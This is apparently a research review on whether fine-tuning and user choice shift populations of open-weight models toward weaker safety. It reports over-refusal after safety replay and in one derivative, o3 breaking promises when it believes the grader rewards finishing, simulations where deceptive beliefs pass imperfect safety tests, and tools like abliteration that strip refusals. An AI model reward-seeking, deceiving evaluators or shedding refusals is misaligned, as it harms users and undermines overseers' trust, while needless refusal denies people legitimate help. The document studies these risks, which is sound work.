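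Replay can also make models refuse more harmless requests. In a harder test, where the training data included some harmful material, models trained with replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It is also hard to tell which method is best. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty ways to repair or protect safety, and note that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge.

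The bias in fine-tuning can therefore change, whereas a species' excess of transitions stays nearly fixed over many generations. A developer who knows about the bias can remove most of it with modest effort. It matters most among the many people who fine-tune models for other purposes and never test their safety.

### Why refusal is easy to lose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the parameters of one model, Qwen3-8B, while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They compared the parameters' movement with two directions, one towards a harmful version of the model and the other towards a safer version. The parameters moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. We would not expect such steady movement in one direction if fine-tuning changed the parameters at random.

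The comparison is not quite even, however. Wang and colleagues trained the harmful reference model to imitate given answers, as they did in the harmless run, but obtained the safe reference by a different method. Some of the movement may reflect this shared training method and have little to do with harm.

As the parameters moved, a safety score fell only from about 5 to about 4 over most of the distance, then dropped below 1. A short run that seems to do no damage may therefore bring a model closer to a sharp fall in safety. If so, the average change over short runs would understate the problem.

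Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. For refusals, 49% of the measured sensitivity lay along the single most sensitive direction in each part of the network, compared with 27% for science questions. A behaviour that depends on so few directions should be easier to disrupt. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer had risen 11-fold, while that of science answers had barely changed.

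They conclude that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and teaches it to connect a harmful request with a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection. When they copied the activity of the last layer from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, this restored 97% of the difference between the signals for refusing and complying. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any computation follows the last layer, so copying its activity is close to copying the answer. Better evidence is that the signal for refusing still grew through the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, where the signal for complying overtook it. The quick recovery with ten safety examples also fits their conclusion.

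### Does refusal stand for values?

A model that complies with a harmful request may still recognize it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activity inside fine-tuned models, even though the models had become more compliant across the board. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same separation between recognizing harm and refusing to help with it. The Mexican tetra is a rough parallel because it went blind in caves while nearly all of its vision genes stayed intact.

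Whether this is a change in values depends on what we mean by "values". What the model recognized internally makes no difference to someone harmed by its help. But people who worry about the values of AI systems usually care about honesty, fairness and a willingness to accept correction as well as refusals. A model could tell the truth or lie whether it kept all of its refusals or lost them.

Compliance is a crude measure even of harm. Fraser and colleagues checked how toxic the answers were when two models complied with requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning raised the average toxicity of Mistral's answers. The other model, Llama, complied more often after fine-tuning, but its answers were about as toxic as before, and at least one answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

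On this evidence, we should be fairly confident that ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal, but much less confident that it tends to weaken anything else we would call a value. Refusal may well be unusually fragile because most other training rewards models for answering the question, which is the opposite of refusing.

### Reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

The fine-tuning experiments above train a model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can push a model in a different direction, towards reward-seeking, which means doing what it predicts the grader will reward even when its users or developers want something else.

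Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the task.

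The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This test concerns honesty directly, unlike the tests of refusal.

The result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and Højmark and colleagues note that pleasing the grader works in many kinds of task. But two cases are too few to tell whether variety explains the difference.

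Some researchers now use evolutionary theory to describe such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation within a single training run. In a small simulated example, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common if it was positively correlated with the rewarded behaviour, and less common if it was negatively correlated. A trait that never appeared in any output could not spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make particular traits more common.

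Reinforcement learning thus works by selection among a model's behaviours. But in a population of models, a whole training run is a single change between a model and its derivative, and if such runs usually favour reward-seeking, that change is biased towards it. The direction of the bias depends on what developers reward. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes work in which OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and saw improvements on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

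### Do researchers publish mainly the harmful results?

A finding that harmless data broke a model's safety makes a better paper than a finding that nothing happened. This probably distorts the fine-tuning literature to some extent, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Researchers who propose a method of protection also have to show damage that it prevents, which gives them an incentive to choose settings where ordinary fine-tuning does a lot of damage. The failed replication on Olmo appeared as a blog post, whose author called the outcome "bad for my research, good for Olmo's alignment".

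Still, selective publication explains the direction of the effect poorly. Fraser and colleagues were studying the reliability of safety scores, so they could have published whichever way the scores moved. Guo and colleagues included the two LoRA runs that made released models safer, although their paper is about how fragile safety is. The models and data are public and the experiments are fairly cheap, so anyone who repeatedly found no effect could publish a striking refutation.

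The size of the effect is less certain. The best-known figures come from full-parameter training that also seriously damaged general knowledge, or from models that had just received extra safety training and had no room to improve. Short LoRA runs on released models gave mixed results, and a modest number of unpublished runs could change the sign of their average. In runs with thousands of examples, safety fell in almost every comparison with unselected data, so it would take a very large number of unpublished runs to change the sign.

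## Records of published models and of what users choose

In the controlled experiments, researchers picked the training data and nobody chose among the results. Elsewhere, thousands of people fine-tune models for their own purposes and publish them, and others decide which to download. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts openly available models and their descriptions.

### Family trees of 1.86 million models

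Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. People who publish a derivative can tag it with the name of the model it came from, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts with a model from IBM and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 children, five are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed versions. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

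The team measured how alike two models are by comparing their metadata, the short structured descriptions that list details such as a model's task, languages and licence. They counted the terms in each description and gave more weight to terms that few models share. Scores range from 0 for two descriptions with no terms in common to 1 for two with the same terms in the same proportions. The team reached the same conclusions with five other measures, some of which used the models' longer documentation. The comparison covered only fine-tunes, because merged models have more than one parent and compressed models seldom have descendants.

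Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If a parent's description has 20 terms and each child changes two of them at random, each child differs from the parent in two terms, and the children usually differ from each other in about four. If both children instead make the same two changes, they match each other exactly but still differ from the parent in two terms. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

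Some of this resemblance may come from record-keeping. All the children of one parent have a tag naming it, and the parent lacks that tag. Fine-tuning software also writes standard text into many descriptions. Two models can therefore have very similar descriptions but behave differently.

Laufer and colleagues also followed individual traits. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models. They ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the order, and 84% did. If changes were random, about half would fit any given order. Company licences such as Google's for Gemma, which forbids some uses, tend to come early, and licences with few or no restrictions tend to come late. Some derivatives may therefore break the terms of the model they came from. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents,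 most often English, and their documentation is about half as long. About 30% have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

The team reads these trends as responses to pressures, suggesting that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, that the market for products in English is strong, and that automatic tools have made careful documentation seem unnecessary. These hypotheses are plausible, but the trends do not show that users select for any of these traits. In the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, however many people use the child. Selection on licences would appear as a difference in downloads or descendants between models with different licences.

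Downloads show the opposite trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences allowing open use make up a shrinking share of downloads, mainly because licences with rules on acceptable use are gaining share. Both trends can be real, because thousands of little-used derivatives may adopt looser licences while most downloads go to a few company models with stricter ones.

Laufer and colleagues did not measure safety, and we cannot tell from a model's licence whether it will refuse harmful requests. Their study shows that a large population of models can change in a consistent direction, but only testing the models themselves can show whether safety does too.

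### Safety tests of published derivatives

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested 14 small models from two families. They began with four models of one to two billion parameters that had many derivatives on Hugging Face, about 2,700 in all. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300, and a language model scored how well the documentation of each described its task, training method, data and safety. They then read the best-documented entries, chose a varied set by hand, and kept two families for testing. They deliberately included models that had been altered to be unsafe, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of published derivatives is unsafe.

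Two of the 14 are the official chat models used for comparison. Another is the original Llama model from before its developer trained it to follow instructions, which Han and Takahashi count as a fine-tune in their Llama average. The table covers the other 11 and shows how far each derivative's scores differ from the official model's, on 100-point scales where higher is better. The safety score is 100 minus the average attack success rate on five tests.

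| Derivative | Family | Safety | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Llama | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
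| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Eight of the 11 are less safe than the official model. Two of them look like deliberate alterations: "Abliterated", from which someone removed refusals, and "hh_harmful", apparently trained on harmful examples. Without those two, six of nine are less safe, and a fair coin would give at least six heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time. On average, safety fell by 3.1 points in the Llama derivatives and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen ones. These results are very weak evidence for a bias towards weaker safety. The loss of knowledge and reasoning is much clearer, since all 11 scored lower.

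A higher safety score is not always an improvement. Qwen3-1.7B-FC rose 18.5 points on safety but fell 29.7 points on accepting harmless requests, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Results from tests of medical models are also mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of medical safety tests in Japanese, two published medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models they came from. The smaller model scored 4.50 and its parent 5.60, while the larger scored 4.85 and its parent 6.40.

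Nakao and Takemoto (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Fourteen of the models were published medical models, which they paired with general-purpose counterparts. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall, though this result does not rule out a modest loss of safety.

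The robot test is useful because most models in it had plenty of room to become safer, unlike in many of the controlled experiments. The median open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) violated medical ethics in 72.8% of responses.

*TRIDENT* (2025) reports that several specialised legal and financial models were among the least safe it covered. This is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because comparing them with other general models does not show whether the models they were fine-tuned from were safer.

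These audits suggest that the bias may be smaller or less consistent among published derivatives than in the controlled experiments, though they do not contradict those experiments. People who publish models use many methods and kinds of data, and some probably take care to preserve safety. The audits are also small. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a base model's safety evaluation provides little information about its derivatives, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates those derivatives before use.

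### What attracts downloads

If users selected models for safety, safer models should get more downloads than similar, less safe ones. None of the studies here compares downloads of safer and less safe models across a large set of derivatives, and none includes a survey of what developers or firms look for in a model. The available evidence concerns qualities other than safety.

Users often miss even large differences in ability. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 30 of two million, account for 95% of downloads. The team tested more than 2,000 models from four families, comparing fine-tunes only within a family so that they all needed the same computing power to run. Every family contained little-used models that beat the popular ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, one scored 96.0%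 on mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular version.

More than 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of their performance on the tasks they were good at. If users miss a 13-point difference in mathematics, they are unlikely to select accurately for safety, which is harder to measure.

Users could still favour safety without intending to. In the smaller of two Qwen families that Kahana and colleagues studied, the two official releases accounted for over 80% of downloads. People who stay with an official release avoid the side effects of other people's fine-tuning.

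In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 66,909 models on 31 features, such as file size, licence and links to research papers, to find what distinguishes popular models from unpopular ones. The median length of documentation was 451 words for the most downloaded tenth and 234 for the bottom 80%. A program they trained to predict popularity from these features ranked a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one 86% of the time.

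The program predicted popularity fairly well without any safety scores, since none of the 31 features measures how a model behaves. This does not show that users ignore safety, because developers who write thorough documentation may also take more care over safety, and well-known developers may attract downloads whatever they write. Wu and colleagues also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier filters. Most published models therefore give researchers almost no information about what users prefer.

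### Dislike of refusals

In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. These refusals apparently concerned questions the system could not answer, so the results are only indirect evidence of how users react when harmful requests are refused.

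How a model refuses seems to matter a great deal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that included explanations and alternatives over flat denials. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the style of the response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged it, while the intent behind the request accounted for less than 0.1%.

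Developers can therefore please users by refusing more helpfully, without helping with anything harmful, or by refusing less often. If models that refuse fewer harmless requests also tend to refuse fewer harmful ones, people who only want a less irritating model will end up choosing a less safe one. This would be selection for weaker safety even though nobody wants help with anything harmful.

### Deliberate removal of refusals

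Some users want models that never refuse. A technique called abliteration changes a model's parameters to suppress refusals. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The uses it describes include pornography, planning violence and cybersecurity research. In the article, the developer of one abliteration tool objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

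Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and found that they complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Such models are examples of directed change, because their makers want fewer refusals and use a method that reduces them. They are therefore not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety by accident, and anyone who counts them with ordinary fine-tunes will overestimate the mutation bias.

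Records of published models are evidence of demand. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 deliberately altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per altered model. The most active publisher of these copies takes requests from the public. People who request copies because a model refuses less are selecting for weaker safety. To measure the strength of this selection, we would need to know how many copies people make of comparable ordinary models. If those also averaged 2.4 copies each, the altered models would have no advantage in copying.

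Demand for altered models seems modest compared with demand for ordinary ones. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories of altered models, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The teams searched for altered models in different ways, which may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

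Platforms do little to counter this demand. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% as unsuitable for some audiences, and a marked model can remain available. 10a Labs reports that one account with 936 repackaged models has since disappeared from the site, but that copies persist elsewhere. Services that run models for their customers may be more selective. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The low count could be due to screening, low demand, or customers preferring to run such models privately.

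### Uploads are not use

The number of altered models can rise without any change in what users want. In November 2025, a tool called Heretic reduced the work of altering a model to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. In evolutionary terms, Heretic raised the rate of directed change.

Use followed a different course, with new applications built on altered models rising from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, made the models easier to install. 10a Labs found these applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so its count excludes private use.

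Most uploads also have few descendants or none. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 16,977 models flagged for software vulnerabilities, which are a different problem from unsafe values. Only 136 of those models had been the base for another fine-tuned model. Some family trees in the records of Laufer and colleagues reach nearly 40 generations, but in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with two or more rounds of derivation account for only 7% of downloads.

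Downloads measure use better than uploads do, but still poorly. Someone who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it each time, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Results also depend on which models researchers count. *The ATOM Report* (2026) measures the adoption of open models but leaves out copies repackaged for home computers, including those in the GGUF file format. More than half of the altered models that Sokhansanj found use GGUF, so this measure would miss many of them.

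### Three explanations for the same trend

Suppose the share of published models that comply with most harmful requests rises from 10% to 20% in a year. At least three processes could produce this rise, so the share alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Biased change | Derivatives are less safe than their parents even when their makers did not intend to alter safety |
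| Deliberate alteration | The rise comes mainly from models whose makers set out to remove refusals |
| Users' preference | Less safe models gain more downloads or descendants than equally capable, safer ones |

If users are indifferent to safety, it doesn't affect how often they copy a model, so biased or deliberate change can accumulate unopposed. If they prefer models that refuse less, such models can spread even when fine-tuning is unbiased. These two cases can be hard to tell apart. Biologists have the same difficulty with cavefish, which may have lost their eyes because mutations accumulated unopposed or because selection favored eye loss.

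Users seem to differ in what they select for. Most downloads go to a few models, and we do not know how much safety influences that choice. A smaller group seeks out models that refuse less, and many other people may dislike refusals but tolerate them. Average selection across all users could therefore be close to zero even if some groups select strongly, and the balance could differ between a hospital buying software and a hobbyist choosing a chatbot.

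Researchers could separate these explanations with existing methods. Kahana and colleagues have shown that researchers can test more than 2,000 published models for ability. If the same models were also tested for safety, comparing each fine-tune with its parent, excluding deliberate alterations, would help to measure bias. Examining how later downloads vary with safety, among models of similar ability from equally well-known developers, would help to measure selection.

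## Population models for AI: could biased fine-tuning shift the whole?

Suppose fine-tuning weakens safety more often than it strengthens it, and users give safety little weight when choosing models. Whether a whole population of models then becomes less safe depends on how many rounds of fine-tuning models go through, how often safe models replace degraded ones, and how users find their models. Nobody has measured all of this in a real population, so for now we rely on calculation and simulation.

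### An illustrative population

Suppose developers fine-tune every model in a population once per round, and each derivative replaces its parent. Fine-tuning degrades 20% of the safe models (u = 0.2) and happens to restore 2% of the degraded ones (v = 0.02), and users ignore safety. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Neither the controlled experiments nor the audits of published models are enough to estimate u and v for a real population.

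If every model starts out safe, 20% are degraded after one round, 36% after two and 48% after three. The share passes 80% in the ninth round and eventually settles at 91%, the value given by the two-state formula u/(u + v).

Real populations do not consist only of the descendants of their first members. Companies release new base models, and people abandon old ones. Let r be the share of the population that new, safe base models replace at the end of each round. If x is the degraded share in one round, the share in the next is

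x′ = (1 − r)[x(1 − v) + (1 − x)u]

and it settles at

x = (1 − r)u/[r + (1 − r)(u + v)]

With r = 0.3, the degraded share is 0.14/0.454, or 31%. With r = 0.1, it is 60%, and keeping it below 10% would require replacing about 64% of the population every round. Far smaller resets would be enough at the mutation rates of ordinary genes. If u were one in a million, replacing 1% of the population each round would keep the degraded share at about one in ten thousand.

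Users could also oppose the bias. Without resets and with no recovery (v = 0), safe models survive in the long run only if selection exceeds the rate of loss, so s must be above 0.2. People would have to make fewer than 80 derivatives of a degraded model for every 100 of a safe one. The table shows the long-run degraded share for three levels of preference, with the recovery rate back at 2%.

| Derivatives people make of a degraded model | Degraded share without resets | Degraded share with 30% resets |
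|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer than of a safe model | 75% | 26% |
| As many as of a safe model | 91% | 31% |
| 50% more than of a safe model | 96% | 43% |

With these rates, resets matter much more than a moderate preference for safety. Every case in the table ends in a mixture of safe and degraded models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar outcome in a simulation of 512 users of AI assistants, who imitated more successful users and sometimes changed their choices at random. The population fluctuated around a typical mixture of choices and never settled on one.

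Resets help less if some of the new base models are degraded. If a tenth of them are, the long-run share of degraded models rises from 31% to 37%. If they are degraded as often as the rest of the population, resets have no effect and the share returns to 91%. This could happen if companies trained new models on the output of existing ones without checking it.

### Chance losses and directional bias

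Four formal accounts of AI populations from 2026 are relevant to this example. Only one includes a bias that its author measured, and that bias is not towards weaker safety. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats a model trained on an earlier model's output as its offspring. It represents the parent's knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency. The child learns from a finite sample of these items, so rare ones can disappear by chance. This is exactly the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before.

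Trained networks depart from this process in consistent directions. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and Gilestro reproduces this by adding mutation towards a fixed distribution. An image-generating network instead concentrated on its most common outputs. When Gilestro repeatedly trained a fresh copy on the previous copy's drawings of handwritten digits, the number of kinds of digit it could draw fell from 30 to one within 15 generations.

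This is a real bias in inheritance, but it could make models either more or less safe. Concentrating on the most common response would make a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests refuse more consistently, but it would remove the refusals from a model that refuses only occasionally.

Gilestro also finds that a few real examples in each generation prevent most of the loss of diversity due to chance. As long as real examples are a small minority of the training data, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level, where m is the number of real examples per generation. One example preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the training set contains 200 items or two million. The same number works at both sizes because, as the training set grows, chance losses shrink along with the share of real examples.

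A steady bias, such as fine-tuning that degrades 20% of safe models, is as strong in a large population as in a small one, so the effect of resets depends on the share of models they replace. In the illustrative population, ten new safe base models per round would hold the degraded share at 43% if there were 50 models in all, but at 91% if there were a million. Gilestro's reassuring result about small numbers of real examples therefore does not show that a few safe releases would be enough.

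Preserving diversity on average does not preserve every rare item. If an item appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, a generation's training data needs about 10,000 real examples to have a 63% chance of including it. The examples also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro's simulation drew all its real data from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when it spread the same amount of data over ten topics. This seems relevant to safety, because ordinary data about mathematics or law would be a poor way to preserve refusals of an unusual kind of harmful request.

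Gilestro also followed real language models over six generations. Each of three lineages learned one new skill per generation, from 300 new examples and 150 examples of skills it had learned earlier. In lineages that never merged with others, accuracy on previously taught skills stayed near 78%, and the first skill did not erode. Repeated fine-tuning therefore need not cause a cumulative loss of earlier skills if developers keep including old examples. However, the experiment did not test refusals. Old examples also made up a third of the training data, which is probably more than a developer with no interest in preserving safety would include.

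### Selection on an imperfect test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, asks what happens when people do select on safety but measure it badly. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment signal, which determines how well it scores on a safety test, and a true value, which represents its actual effect on the world. Models with better scores leave more offspring, and true value has no direct influence on how many they leave. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

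The simplest version has no mutation. If signal and value are uncorrelated, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive at the start and, on average, 35% at the end. Selection removes beliefs with poor signals, including many that are good, so deceptive beliefs make up more of what remains. If signal and value are perfectly correlated, no beliefs are deceptive. Stronger selection mostly makes the population reach its final state sooner and hardly changes the final share of deceptive beliefs.

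In a later version, beliefs fall into beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. Even when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Part of this increase may come from the definition, because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its value is slightly negative and its signal is positive.

Eicher then adds mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with random ones from the whole pool. Under the strongest selection in this set of runs, the average test score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it, because mutation gave selection more variation to act on. True value did not improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest, a small difference given how much results varied between runs in the previous version.

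The simulation has no separate term for mutation bias, but without selection, random replacement would still move the population towards the composition of the pool that replacements are drawn from. If a third of the beliefs in the pool were deceptive, the share of deceptive beliefs in the population would move towards a third. A researcher could represent biased fine-tuning by using a pool with more harmful beliefs and keeping the rest of the simulation the same.

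Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when Eicher made no other change. Making evaluators better at recognizing true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points without significantly lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so combining all three may not be necessary.

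Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives the most general account of mutation, using a table, Q, of the probabilities that a model of one type produces a successor of each type. In the two-state example, a safe parent produces a degraded successor with probability u and a safe one with probability 1 − u, while a degraded parent produces a safe successor with probability v and a degraded one with probability 1 − v. The theory allows for biased mutation because u and v can differ, but Dalla Riva does not estimate these probabilities for safety.

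The types in this theory differ in which features of the world a model can tell apart, such as valid and invalid computer code. If people consistently reuse the models that perform best, selection favours models that make the distinctions people test for, within the limits of the available changes. In one experiment with tiny models, selection raised the share of code with intact brackets in the training recipes from an average of 47% to 89% in 25 generations. The models learned to tell valid code from scrambled code without labels.

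Dalla Riva expects models to fail on distinctions that matter neither for predicting text nor for the tests people use to choose models. If we apply this to safety, a population of models has little protection from a bias when ordinary training gives them no reason to refuse and nobody selects for refusal. This extends the theory, because Dalla Riva notes that the theory does not concern honesty and that a model can make every relevant distinction and still mislead people.

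People may also fail to select for safety even when they benefit from it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes benefits that reach all AI lineages from rewards that go only to those that behave well. Suppose careful models increase public trust in AI, and sales of both careful and careless models rise. The careful models then gain no advantage over their competitors. If taking care puts a model at a competitive disadvantage, it lasts only where people reward the particular models that do it.

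### How long learned conduct lasts

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies of one AI agent. In each situation, a copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct, such as withholding a confidential document. Copies that take the rewarded action reproduce and the others do not. Offspring inherit the policy exactly, so the model has no mutation term, but learning can change the policy in a consistent direction.

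Suppose that an agent first works among people who always reward the rule, and then enters a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. The agent decides by counting past rewards. If it starts with no preference, its probability of breaking the rule after h exposures among people and n in the sandbox is

(1 + n)/(2 + h + n)

After 100 exposures among people, an agent needs 100 in the sandbox before it breaks the rule half the time. The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, a violation is more likely than not within 12 sandbox exposures. With 1,000 earlier exposures among people, that number rises only to 37. If the evaluator checks many copies at once, the number is divided by roughly the square root of the number of copies.

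An agent that gradually forgets old experience is much easier to change. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, seven exposures in the sandbox will reverse it, however long the agent spent among people. Real refusals seem closer to this case, since extra safety training gave little protection against full-parameter fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, because their harmless examples did not reward models for helping with harmful requests. But it suggests that more safety training at the start may do little to reduce u, and that developers may need to repeat some of it in every round.

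### Which derivative users find first

Arrival bias could affect a single choice, without the several rounds over which mutation pressure builds up. Suppose, for illustration, that no available model can summarize medical notes in Welsh, and several people begin fine-tuning models to do it. Degraded derivatives arise four times as often as safe ones, but users are 1.5 times as likely to adopt a safe one they come across as a degraded one. If they take the first adequate model they find, the B/K formula gives odds of 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, that it is degraded.

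The formula applies only if suitable derivatives are rare enough to arrive one at a time. *Trust or Check?* (2026) makes a similar assumption about new strategies in a model of AI users and creators. The probability of moving from one strategy to another then depends on how likely a single newcomer is to take over. The model does not allow for some strategies arising more often than others. Rare arrivals are plausible for a Welsh medical model but not for a general chatbot. Gilestro reports that Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and users looking for a chatbot can choose among many at once.

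A ranked catalogue removes the advantage of arriving first, but its effect on safety depends on how users choose from it. If they always prefer a safe model to an equally capable degraded one, a single safe model in the catalogue is enough. If each derivative has a one in five chance of being safe, a catalogue of ten independent derivatives has an 89% chance of including at least one safe model, while a catalogue of three has a 49% chance.

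If users choose the model with the greatest ability and ignore safety, and the two are unrelated, the chosen model is degraded four times in five, because four in five of the candidates are. These odds of 4 to 1 are worse than the 2.7 to 1 for users who took the first adequate model, because those users had some preference for safe models.

A slight preference for safety has an intermediate effect. If users pick from the catalogue at random, except that they are 1.5 times as likely to pick any given safe model as any given degraded one, the odds are again 2.7 to 1 in favour of degraded models. This time the reason is that there are more degraded models, and the order of arrival makes no difference. If people then keep copying the adopted models with the same preference, and nobody adds new derivatives, the odds fall to 1.8, 1.2 and then 0.8 to 1, so safe models lead after four rounds of choice.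 New derivatives in every round would slow this or prevent it, because selection would again be working against mutation pressure.

### Limits of the biological comparison

Most AI lineages are short. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as we would expect if people moved on to newer base models. Suppose that 7% of downloads are of models with two or more rounds of derivation, as on Hugging Face, and the rest are of models fine-tuned once. At u = 0.2, degraded models would account for only about 25% of downloads, even if 91% of the models with longer histories were degraded. The long-run balance is therefore a poor forecast when people keep starting again from new base models.

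Public family trees do not show all inheritance, however, because companies also train new models on text that earlier models produced. Gilestro cites documented cases in which such text made up more than 98% of the data for safety and related training. A lineage can therefore continue through the training data even when a company builds the new model from scratch. In Gilestro's simulation, a population whose own impoverished output became its new standard never recovered what it had lost, even if it later received real data.

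Developers also choose many of the changes they make. Dalla Riva notes that engineers see a failure and design an improvement, which other companies then copy. Offspring models can also inherit what their parents learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. A good safety method, or a method for removing refusals, could therefore spread through a population of models far faster than a useful mutation spreads through a population of animals.

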